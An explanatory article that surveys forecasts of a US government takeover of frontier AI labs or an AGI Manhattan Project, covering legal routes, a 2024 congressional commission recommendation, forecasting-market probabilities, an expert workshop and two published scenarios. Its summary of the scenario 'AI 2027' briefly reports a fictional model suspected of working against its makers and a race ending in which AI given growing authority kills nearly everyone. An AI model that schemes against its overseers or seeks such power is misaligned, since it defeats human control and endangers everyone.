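# Forecasts of a US government AGI project or the nationalization of frontier AI labs

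## What would count as a takeover, and the 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

A few companies, most of them American, train the world's most capable AI models. These frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The US government directed the early development of nuclear weapons and spaceflight, and some observers expect it to want similar control over AGI. Since 2024, forecasters, scenario writers and a congressional commission have considered whether and when the government will take over a frontier lab or run a crash programme of its own.

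Published estimates run from about 10% to about 65%, and much of that gap comes from wording. Forecasting platforms settle each question by written rules, called resolution criteria, and two estimates are comparable only if their rules count the same event as a yes. The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says both that the United States "is not close to formal nationalization today" and that "soft nationalization is already underway". It could therefore support either a yes or a no if the question is only whether the government will nationalize the labs.

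### From oversight to ownership

Hard nationalization means that the government owns most of a company or directs it comprehensively. Soft nationalization means that the government gains wide power over a company through licences, vetoes, board seats or embedded officials, without owning it. Several milder arrangements sit below both, and a new government laboratory sits somewhat to one side. Roughly from weakest to strongest:

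| Form of involvement | What the government gains | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and vetoes over models | Test results, advance notice, perhaps power to delay or block a release | Regulation; soft nationalization if the veto is broad |
| Equity stake (a share of ownership) | A share of the company's value, perhaps some votes | Partial state ownership |
| Defence contracts | Access to models, and the influence of a large customer | Procurement |
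| Compelled work | A place at the front of the queue, whether or not the company wants the order | Industrial mobilisation |
| Direction of a company | Decisions on what the lab trains, for whom, and who may use it | Hard nationalization |
| Majority ownership | Control of the board | Hard nationalization |
| New government laboratory or consortium | A project of its own, with staff and computers from the labs or from elsewhere | AGI Manhattan Project |

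The order is approximate, since a non-voting 10% stake gives the government less say than the power to refuse a licence. The last row also differs in kind, because the government could build a laboratory without interfering with any company, and it could also seize a company without building anything. Nationalizing a lab is therefore a separate event, with a separate probability, from an AGI Manhattan Project, which is a single, very large, government-led programme named after the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War.

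The Cairo Review essay describes how Washington might increase its control over the labs in stages. It would start with visibility (reporting rules, model tests, disclosure of large computing clusters), move to conditional permission for risky training runs and releases, and then to operational integration, with classified development work and government priority over chips and power. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if those stages fail or a crisis occurs. The labs are tied to cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and consumer products, and a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. The essay predicts something closer to the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in an emergency. This is one analyst's judgement, and the essay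 gives no probability. The stages could make a takeover either less or more likely. Each gives officials part of what ownership would give them, which weakens the case for the next stage, but it also builds the staff and habits that a takeover would need.

The government may not need to own the labs to centralise frontier AI development fully. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that a few companies control. If the president declared that computing capacity essential to national defence and a government project ordered most of it, chipmakers and cloud companies would have to serve the project first. The labs would keep their shareholders and boards, but they would have little computing capacity left for training and could keep working at the frontier only by joining the project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized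 AGI Project*, describes this as a possible de facto ban on frontier training outside the project, with a result close to nationalization but no change of owner. A forecasting question about majority government ownership would then resolve no, even though one about a single government-led project would probably resolve yes.

### The legal routes

That scheme rests on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The president can require a company to accept a contract and fill it before its other orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and needed for defence, and that defence needs cannot be met by ordinary means without serious disruption. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that, read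 literally, these powers appear to extend to monopolising computing power. Whether a president could use them that way in practice is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Two details make the Act a weaker tool against a lab than against a chip factory. Its priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government can place an order with a company but cannot conscript its researchers. Commerce Department regulations also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. A lab that sells access to a finished model could argue that it does not supply new models trained to government specifications. Courts have rarely ruled on such orders to software companies. The question became more urgent in early 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

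President Biden also used the Act in a milder way in his executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report their plans and safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Critics objected that Congress had written the law to get goods produced, not to regulate an industry. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order did not require companies to run any particular test or report any particular capability. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

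A government that wants ownership has to get it some other way. The simplest is to buy shares from a willing company, as the Trump administration did with the chipmaker Intel. If the owners refuse, the government can take property for public use under the Fifth Amendment, but a statute must authorize the taking, and the government must pay just compensation, normally the market value. The original Defense Production Act authorized the government to requisition property, but Congress let that title lapse in 1953. An AI lab would be especially hard to price, because much of its value lies in the skill of employees who could resign right after the takeover.

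A president who tried to take over an AI lab without a statute would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a steelworkers' strike, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman relied on the general powers of the presidency. Requisition under the Defense Production Act was still available then, but the administration considered it too slow and cumbersome. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the seizure was unlawful, because only Congress could authorise it and Congress had not. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard test. It held that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and least when the action goes against Congress's will.

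By that test, an executive order seizing OpenAI without authorization from Congress would probably fail. An order under the Defense Production Act would have a stronger but largely untested legal basis. An act of Congress would be the safest route, though the government would still have a duty to compensate. According to The Cairo Review, a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the steel case, the government nominally held the mills for nearly eight weeks before it lost. If it held a lab that briefly, a forecasting question about a takeover might resolve as yes or no depending on its wording.

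### The commission's 2024 recommendation

The best-known official call for an AGI Manhattan Project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which had no power to start one. Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to monitor the security effects of trade with China. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members. The commission holds hearings, publishes a report of around 800 pages each year and makes recommendations, which Congress is free to ignore. Leland Miller, one of the commissioners, said in an interview for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that many people in Washington work on today's issues, while the commission tries to look further out.

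On 19 November 2024, the commission placed a government AGI project first among its 32 recommendations, five months after the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted one in a widely read essay. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. Under the same recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority, with funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI ecosystem a "DX rating", the higher of two priority grades under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any orders with the lower grade or no grade.

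These measures are modest for something called a Manhattan Project. Multiyear contracts would let companies build data centres knowing they had been promised several years of government business, and the priority rating would send chips and equipment to the project ahead of other buyers. In the table above, this amounts to defence contracting plus some compelled work. The recommendation includes no government laboratory, director, budget or deadline, and it leaves the labs with their owners. Even if Congress had enacted both measures in full, forecasters could still have disagreed about whether an AGI Manhattan Project existed. The priority rating is still the part most worth watching, because it is a milder version of the computing monopoly that Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

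The proposal's goal was as unclear as its means. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled humans would meet the first condition but not the second, so the programme would have had no agreed endpoint.

All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report, but they were voting on the whole document, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly each of them felt about the first item. The evidence for that item was thin. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times in 793 pages, always in passages recommending a race to AGI, and it presented no case that China was in such a race. Its own summary put the United States ahead in most of the ingredients of AI, with China advancing quickly. The report also contained elementary errors, including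 references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and at the time an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, made the public case for the proposal. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. Critics disputed the claim of a race, pointing out that China's 2017 national AI plan set targets for industrial growth and regulation. They compared Helberg's warning with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, later told a House committee in written testimony that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, healthcare and government services, and that AGI is not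 their goal. Critics conceded that Beijing could have ambitions it does not publish, but the commission was proposing a wartime mobilisation, and the burden of showing that there was a race fell on its members.

Another argument against a national project would hold even if China were racing. Barnett and Scher (2025) make it in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI. They examine a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. They think such a project would limit the spread of dangerous models, and they rate its risk of misuse as low. But they rate the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of lasting authoritarian rule as high, and conclude that pursuing it would be unacceptably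 dangerous. They favor an internationally agreed halt instead. Although they oppose a national project, they also think that light regulation of private labs cannot last, and they expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic weight.

By December 2026, Congress had neither created the proposed programme nor funded one like it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, but the committee's role is to study the technology rather than build it. Congress did legislate in 2025 to carry out the commission's second recommendation of 2024, which was to end duty-free entry for parcels worth less than $800. That idea already had many backers, so the commission can claim only part of the credit, but the contrast suggests that ranking a recommendation first does little to get it enacted without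 support in Congress.

### The 2025 and 2026 reports

A year later, USCC's public *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) had 28 items, none of which proposed an AGI programme. The commissioners now used the language of a race for quantum computing, and wanted a "Quantum First" national goal by 2030. They presumed that China was "actively racing" to build quantum computers able to break codes, and was probably hiding its best work. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with that initiative. On AI, the commissioners recommended narrower measures, such as tracking exported chips and renting China access to advanced ones through the cloud instead of selling them. They also recommended a government-owned, contractor-run plant, the model used in the original Manhattan Project, to make drones.

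The second of the ten key recommendations, as ranked on USCC's *Recommendations* page, only refers readers to a classified annex on "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". The AGI programme could have moved there, but so could many other things, and a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need appropriations that Congress could hardly keep secret for long.

The commission's interest in AI has, if anything, grown since. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper published in March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on a different risk, that China will gain its advantage by using open models throughout its factories and collecting the data, which controls on training chips might not prevent. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's bid to control the whole chain of AI production, from chips to finished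 models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, says the annual report makes 30 recommendations. The ones it describes on AI include independent security reviews of Chinese open models in sensitive uses, and a requirement that chip exporters certify that sales to China do not crowd out American needs. The news report mentions no AGI programme, though it is too short to cover all 30 recommendations. A complete change of personnel does not explain the shift, since Randall Schriver and Mike Kuiken, the chair and vice chair who presented the 2026 report, were both among the twelve who approved the 2024 one.

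## What forecasting platforms and an expert workshop estimate

Users of three forecasting websites have estimated the probability of a government takeover of an AI company or of a government AGI project. Their 2026 estimates for a takeover by about the end of the decade range from 21% to 65%. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked eleven specialists how likely the government is to lead the project that builds the first very powerful AI, and their average answer was 34%.

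The websites produce their numbers differently. Metaculus pools users' probabilities into one community prediction, and users compete for accuracy scores rather than betting. On Manifold, users trade yes and no shares for play money, and the site displays the price as a probability. A trader who thinks 30% is too low buys yes shares, which pushes the price up. Kalshi customers bet real money. Contracts there cost between one and 99 cents, according to PBS's *Trump administration backs Kalshi and Polymarket*, and pay a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%.

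### What each question counts as yes

Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any US AI company or project, with a deadline at the end of 2028. Kalshi's similar rule, as given by PredictMarketCap (2026), allows a year more and requires the government to take "operational control of any private AI company or project" before 1 January 2030. Under this wording, control of a small, obscure AI company would count as much as control of OpenAI, but a shareholding without control would not count. Kalshi has separate markets on equity stakes, which are the relevant ones for reports such as Deutscher (2026), *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*.

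Manifold's question *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* covers only one company but defines control broadly. The government's authority must be dominant but need not be complete. Credible reports that officials were consistently steering the chief executive's major decisions, or that an agency such as the NSA had copied OpenAI's models, would be enough. A forced shutdown would also count, even if a state government ordered it. Ordinary government contracts and voluntary cooperation by OpenAI would not count.

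Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has the most detailed criteria, with separate prices for hard and soft nationalization. If the government does not own a majority of a company, hard nationalization requires that most of these conditions hold: the staff become federal employees, the government appoints or approves the executives, the research is classified and government-owned, and the government has a monopoly on distributing the products.

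For soft nationalization, the government must have a foothold in at least two of three areas, and one condition is enough in each:

- **Management:** permanent officials inside the company with broad oversight, two or more voting board seats for government appointees, or federal approval of executives.
- **Operations:** any of several rules, such as licences for large training runs, approval of foreign customers, or cybersecurity requirements stricter than the industry norm.
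- **Finance:** special shares with a veto, more than 25% of the voting shares, or a cap on private investors' profits.

A cybersecurity mandate plus two board seats would count as soft nationalization, although many people would call it regulation. A hard nationalization would also resolve the question on soft nationalization as yes, so the probability of soft nationalization should never be lower than that of hard nationalization.

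Two other questions concern a government project, regardless of who owns the labs. The Metaculus user Anthony (2020) asked for a date instead of a probability in *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched*. Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029* is based on Aschenbrenner's forecast. It resolves yes only if at least 200 researchers move to a secure location, the project is mainly a national security effort, and it spends a trillion dollars on computing before the deadline. One trader called the spending condition "a very high bar". Another pointed out that such a project would probably be secret, so people would dispute a "no" resolution.

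The last of the 2026 takeover figures comes from CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030*, a listing of a Manifold market that opened in August 2023. The title does not define nationalization.

| What counts as yes | Platform | Deadline | Estimates, with date and number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government control of any US AI company or project | Metaculus | Before 2029 | 20% (autumn 2025, 82); 23% (June 2026, 111) |
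| Operational control of any private AI company or project | Kalshi, via PredictMarketCap | Before 2030 | 37% (March 2026); 40% (June 2026, 419 contracts traded) |
| Control of OpenAI or its major technologies | Manifold | Before 2030 | 37% (November 2024, 67); 21% (February 2026, 88) |
| Nationalization of a top US lab | Manifold, via CoinRithm | "By 2030" | 42% (February 2025); 65% (June 2026, 39) |
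| Soft nationalization of any frontier AI company | Manifold | By 1 January 2030 | 78% (September 2025, 9) |
| Hard nationalization of any frontier AI company | Manifold | By 1 January 2030 | 47% (September 2025, 9) |
| AGI Manhattan Project with a trillion-dollar outlay | Manifold | Before 2029 | 40% (December 2024, 38); 35% (January 2025, 42) |
| Launch of a Manhattan or Apollo project toward AGI | Metaculus | None; forecasters give a date | Median May 2028 (December 2024, 71); median November 2027 (October 2025, 89) |
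| First AGI comes from a government project | Metaculus | None | 11% (October 2025, 94) |

### Putting the deadlines on one scale

Kalshi's 40% and Metaculus' 23% differ partly because the Kalshi question runs a year longer. A simple way to remove this effect is to assume that the chance of a takeover is the same every year. Call that yearly chance h. The chance of getting through T years without a takeover is then (1 − h)^T, which has to equal 1 − p, where p is the published probability. Solving for h gives:

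h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

In mid-June 2026, about 2.55 years remained until the start of 2029. Metaculus' 23% implies an annual probability of h = 1 − 0.77^(1/2.55), or just under 10%. Kalshi's 40% over 3.55 years implies about 13% a year. Manifold's 65% implies 26% a year if "by 2030" means before 2030 begins, and 21% if it means before 2030 ends. The second reading looks right, since CoinRithm shows the market closing in the first hours of 1 January 2031.

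Assuming a constant chance is crude, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 would put most of the risk around that year, and a new president takes office in January 2029. But it is good enough to show that different deadlines explain only part of the disagreement. If Metaculus' yearly chance held until the end of 2030, its 23% would grow to about 37%, which is about a third of the way to 65%.

### Why the remaining gap is so wide

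Based on their definitions, the Manifold market should be lower than the Metaculus one, because a top lab is a much smaller target than any AI company or project, and nationalization normally means more than control. If wording explains the gap, the most likely reason is that some traders count looser arrangements as nationalization. Consistent with this, the 65% lies between Manifold's prices for hard nationalization (47%) and soft nationalization (78%).

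The 65% would fit the markets on single companies if the labs' chances of a takeover were independent, but they are not. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* stood at 23%, close to the 21% for OpenAI two months earlier. If four leading labs each had an independent 22% chance of a takeover, the chance of at least one takeover would be 1 − 0.78^4, or 63%. But the same president would make the decision for all four, and a war scare or an AI disaster would put them all at risk together. The true figure for at least one takeover should therefore be well below 63%, and it could be not much above the figure for a single company.

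Thin trading probably matters more than any of this. Octagon AI, a site that analyses prediction markets, counted only 419 contracts traded on the Kalshi question by June 2026. Each pays out one dollar, so buyers and sellers together had put up at most $419. The price fell by nine points on 16 April and rose by nine points two days later, with no news to explain either move. With sums this small, a single customer can set the price and nobody earns much by correcting it, so betting real money gives people little reason to be careful.

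Manifold's small markets also contradict each other. In September 2025, *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* stood at 23%, while the hard nationalization market, with a deadline one year later, stood at 47%. Each had nine traders. If both prices were right and referred to the same event, the chance of a nationalization in 2029, given none earlier, would be about 31%, up from less than 8% a year before then. The second market also includes lesser-known developers, priced at 39%, higher than any company it names. That may explain some of the difference, but it would be odd for the government to pass over OpenAI and nationalize a smaller rival.

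Some market prices are out of date. Between January and September 2025, the price for soft nationalization stayed at 78%, the price for hard nationalization rose from 45% to 47%, and the prices for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not change. Only two traders joined in that time, so these numbers are best read as the opinions of a few people in early 2025.

A list of Manifold prices from February 2025 contains a related oddity. Traders gave 42% to the nationalization of a top US lab by 2030, and 45% to the nationalization of any frontier lab by either the US or the UK by 2035. The second forecast adds another government and five more years, yet it was only three points higher. Probably nobody had compared the two, though traders may have thought nationalization would be very unlikely after 2030.

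Of the published figures for a takeover, Metaculus' estimate of roughly 10% a year deserves the most weight. It is recent, comes from 111 forecasters, and fits reasonably well with the larger single-company market, where the chance for OpenAI stood at 21% in February 2026, or about 6% a year. The chance for any company should be somewhat higher than for OpenAI alone. Roughly 10% a year is a substantial risk for something that has never happened to an AI company. But the estimate covers a broad event, so the chance that the government takes over a frontier lab in particular must be lower.

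### How the estimates have moved

The forecast probability of an event happening by a fixed deadline should fall over time if nothing happens, because less time remains. Manifold's forecast for OpenAI rose by 15 points when Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It was at 37% that November and had fallen to 21% by February 2026. If the yearly chance had stayed constant, the passage of time alone would have lowered it to about 30%. The other nine points reflect either a change in traders' views or a change in who was trading.

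By contrast, Metaculus's forecast rose from 20% in autumn 2025 to 23% in June 2026. If the yearly chance had stayed at the roughly 7% implied in autumn, the forecast would have fallen to between 16% and 17% by June because less time remained. The rise to 23% means the implied yearly chance increased by nearly half. Kalshi's forecast also rose, by a smaller amount, between March and June 2026, but this is weak evidence because the market is so thin. Forecasters were evidently reacting to the government's disputes and dealings with AI companies that year.

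Several early deadlines passed without a project. In February 2025, Manifold traders gave an 8% chance that Congress would approve funding for a Manhattan-style AI initiative by 30 June of that year, and Congress did not. In December 2024, the Metaculus forecast for the launch of a Manhattan or Apollo project gave a 25% chance of a launch before 7 October 2025, but the question was still open later in October. Neither outcome shows that the forecast was poor, but ruling out the first quarter of the Metaculus forecast should have moved its median to some time after May 2028. Instead, the median moved earlier, to November 2027, so forecasters had become more confident that a project was near even as the earliest dates passed. The 2024 forecast was very spread out, with the middle half running from October 2025 to December 2038 and nearly a fifth of the probability beyond 2049.

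A launch around 2027 is compatible with the low 11% chance that the first AGI comes from a government project, because the government could start late and lose to a private lab, or a lab abroad could get there first. Milder measures do not look likely either. In June 2025, Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) put the chance of a veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028 at 10%, with only 18 forecasters. That is about 4% a year, lower than the yearly chance of a takeover on the same site, even though a veto is the weaker power. This may be because a formal veto probably needs a law, while an emergency takeover might begin with an order from the president.

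### The expert workshop

The platforms do not show who is forecasting or why. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, reports on a workshop that IAPS designed to provide both kinds of information. They invited 26 people from a list of 82 candidates, and 11 took part in a three-hour online session. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy whose experience included the Pentagon, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

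The workshop used a method called IDEA, for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Participants first wrote their estimates and reasons in private. They then read everyone else's under pseudonyms, looked at data on who had led 35 past American innovations, and argued with each other. Finally, they gave new estimates, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney averaged. Unlike the older Delphi method it derives from, IDEA does not require the group to agree.

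The participants forecast a threshold called AIR-10 rather than AGI, meaning an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new architectures. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the system, then having judges compare the results blind. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to deploy as it saw fit. A project would not qualify if the president could halt a company's training run but the government received no copy of the model, or if the government received a copy but had no say over the training.

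On average, participants gave a 34% chance that a US government project would build the first AIR-10 system, assuming that AIR-10 is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035. The overall probability is 34% multiplied by the chance that this assumption holds, so a reader who thought it 60% likely would get about 20%. The 34% doesn't measure the chance that the government starts a project, since a project that reached AIR-10 after a private lab would count as a no.

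The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Some evidence suggests that skilled forecasters beat subject experts on questions up to a year ahead, which would favour the lower number, but there is hardly any such evidence for questions that run for a decade. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideally rational and fully informed forecaster. The average range was 11% to 61%, and three hours of discussion did little to narrow it. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the historical data, mostly by small amounts, and initial estimates still accounted for about 90% of the variation in final ones.

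#### The form a project would take

The participants also divided the 34% among five forms of project:

| Form | Probability | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government coordinates two or more labs, public or private |
| Private contractor | 9% | One company willingly builds the system under contract |
| Government lab | 4% | One government laboratory does all the work |
| Nationalization | 4% | The work starts in a private lab and finishes in a government one |
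| Legal compulsion | 3% | The government forces one company to build the system |

Consortia and voluntary contracts, under which companies could keep their owners, account for two thirds of the probability. Four participants thought that the government would not want to pick a winner and would rather draw on talent from several companies. Their reasons against nationalization were public opinion and lobbying, the risk that employees would resign in protest, and the lack of any case in the historical data. Some thought compulsion unnecessary because the companies are trying to build such systems anyway, but five participants thought it would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

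The 4% understates the chance of a nationalization in the ordinary sense, because it covers only a takeover during the decisive project. If the government nationalized a lab before that project began, the lab would count as a "government lab". If it nationalized two labs and merged them, they would count as a consortium. A takeover after the model was finished would fall outside the 34%, and two participants considered this more likely than a takeover during training. Even so, the low figure is hard to reconcile with Manifold's 47% for hard nationalization by 2030. Unlike Manifold traders, the workshop participants had to give reasons and divide a fixed total among rival possibilities.

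The workshop's total is much higher than Metaculus' 11% for the first AGI, or the 13% that Anderson-Samways and Delaney quote from the same site for "transformative AI" from a government project. The disagreement is larger than the gap between these percentages, because the Metaculus figures have no 2035 deadline and could include a foreign government's project. Different readings of "government project" may explain some of the gap. Without consortia and contractors, the workshop's remaining forms add up to 11%. There is no evidence that Metaculus forecasters excluded those two forms, but people would most easily disagree about whether a privately owned lab working under a federal contract counts as a government project.

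Participants gave a 46% chance that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project if there were one, and a 54% chance that a civilian body such as the Energy Department would. Experts put the chance of Pentagon or intelligence agency control at 53%, while forecasters put it at 40%. Military control is plausible because national security would be the main motive and the Pentagon has the larger budget, but it might exclude the many foreign researchers at the leading labs.

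The most common objections to a government-led project were timing and the government's preference for leaving development to private companies. Four participants thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. Faster research inside a company is also less visible than a new weapon, and one participant expected labs to pass the threshold "without any government attention". On this view, officials would step in only after a lab had built something obviously important.

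## How two scenarios expect the government to step in

Two widely read scenarios describe how AI might get the government's attention and how officials would respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner published one in June 2024, and a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo published the other in April 2025. Both men are former OpenAI researchers. In both scenarios, the government becomes deeply involved in frontier AI, but neither has hard nationalization as its main forecast.

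### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecasts startling AI advances by 2025 or 2026, and AI agents that automate much of software engineering by 2027 or 2028. As these advances arrive, leading scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that AGI is close. Then something frightens them, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself. Aschenbrenner also thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger for government intervention.

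Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" predicts that people in the Pentagon and Congress will start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project. The project would start between late 2026 and 2028, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location and a trillion-dollar computing cluster being built at record speed. Superintelligence would follow by 2030. As of December 2026, the predicted period for the project's start has only just begun, so its absence is not yet evidence against the forecast.

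He gives two precedents for such a sudden change. In late February 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, yet within weeks much of the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The response to the atomic bomb took longer. Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, but the government only formed a committee and gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort began in December 1941. Both cases suggest that Washington acts late and then very fast. Covid is a poor precedent for a takeover, though, because the government spent trillions without nationalizing hospitals or vaccine makers.

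Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why private labs are unfit to hold superintelligence, and he thinks security alone is reason enough. He doubts that any private company could withstand Chinese espionage at full strength. Defending against it would require vetting and constantly monitoring researchers, having them work in secure government facilities, limiting their freedom to leave, and guarding the data centres.

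He also argues that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, a chief executive should not control it alone, and he notes that the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is probably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days. He thinks competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period, while a single project with a lead would have time to delay a training run by a few months for safety. He expects ordinary regulation to be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. Finally, he argues that only a government could defend data centres from attack or stop hostile states from building their own superintelligence.

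The project he has in mind "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", though he says it might. He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the labs and the large cloud companies. The labs would merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would provide much of the money. Participants in the IAPS workshop would have classed this as a consortium, the form they thought most likely. In a footnote he points out that American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his project would give private companies an unusually large role in building a weapon of mass destruction. Once the initial danger had passed, companies would go back to developing civilian uses, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the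 707 airliner.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", meaning he is predicting the project rather than calling for it, but the chapter does both. He calls the project the only sane option and argues that, if it is inevitable, starting early is better than starting late. Most of his reasons concern what the government ought to do, so they support a prediction only if officials come to share them in time and choose his remedy over a milder one. He is sure that they will, but he offers less argument for this than for any other step.

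### The government's role in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, tells a story month by month. Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster, and Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The other authors are Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, the leading American lab is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

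The American government tightens its hold on OpenBrain in steps:

| Date in the story | What prompts the government | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon wants help with cyber operations, data analysis and research | Signs a contract with a DX rating, the priority grade that the USCC also recommended |
| Early February 2027 | OpenBrain's new model, Agent-2, is almost as good as the best human hackers | Discusses nationalization, then adds security requirements to the contract |
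| Later in February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team |
| May 2027 | AGI looks imminent and research secrets are still leaking | Requires security clearances for people who work on the models |
| August 2027 | AI systems now do most AI research | Wiretaps employees and draws up a plan to seize rival companies' data centres |
| October 2027 | A leaked memo warns that the newest model may be working against its makers | Sets up a joint committee of officials and executives to manage OpenBrain |

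The turning point comes in February, when Chinese agents take less than two hours to copy the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Just before the theft, an official had suggested nationalizing OpenBrain, and a staffer had drafted a memo of options for the president. Other cabinet members thought the idea premature. The president's advisers from the technology industry warned that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and the president put off any major action. In October the White House considers replacing the company's chief executive, but gives up after employees protest. In both cases officials hold back because they need the company to keep working at full speed, and that need grows as the race tightens.

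China goes much further. In mid-2026 its leader begins to nationalize AI research, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. A guarded zone beside a nuclear power plant receives more than 80% of new chips. The American president orders cyberattacks in retaliation for the theft, but they do little damage because China has cut the zone off from outside networks. Even with nearly all of the country's computing capacity, DeepCent has only 10% of the world total in August 2027, compared with OpenBrain's 20%. China centralises because it is behind, and the fact that the United States can stay ahead without doing so is a reason to expect less drastic action from Washington than from Beijing.

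The story then splits into two endings, depending on how the joint committee votes on the suspect model. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses. The government gives OpenBrain's AI more and more authority without ever taking over the company, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain's lead shrinks while it builds a safer model. To protect that lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing capacity to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's capacity rises from 20% to 50%. *AI 2027* calls this a form of soft nationalization, though it is close to the computing monopoly that Hastings-Woodhouse describes.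 It works only because the rival chief executives cooperate. According to a side note, they do not sue, they accept token payments for their computers, and they join the merged project along with many of their staff. China fears that the extra computing capacity will give the United States an insurmountable lead and considers going to war, but the two countries eventually sign a treaty that their AI systems negotiated.

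#### Forecast, illustration and recommendation

The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show how humans might most plausibly stay in control from the same starting point. The pooling of computing capacity, by far the largest use of government power over American companies in the story, therefore appears only in the ending they thought less likely. Their best guess was that the government would set up the joint committee by amending a contract.

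They also do not recommend either path. They prefer slowing down to racing, but reject many of the choices in both endings. Larsen has since argued for a different plan. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* quoted him on spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, with an international agreement and a verified slowdown by the United States and China.

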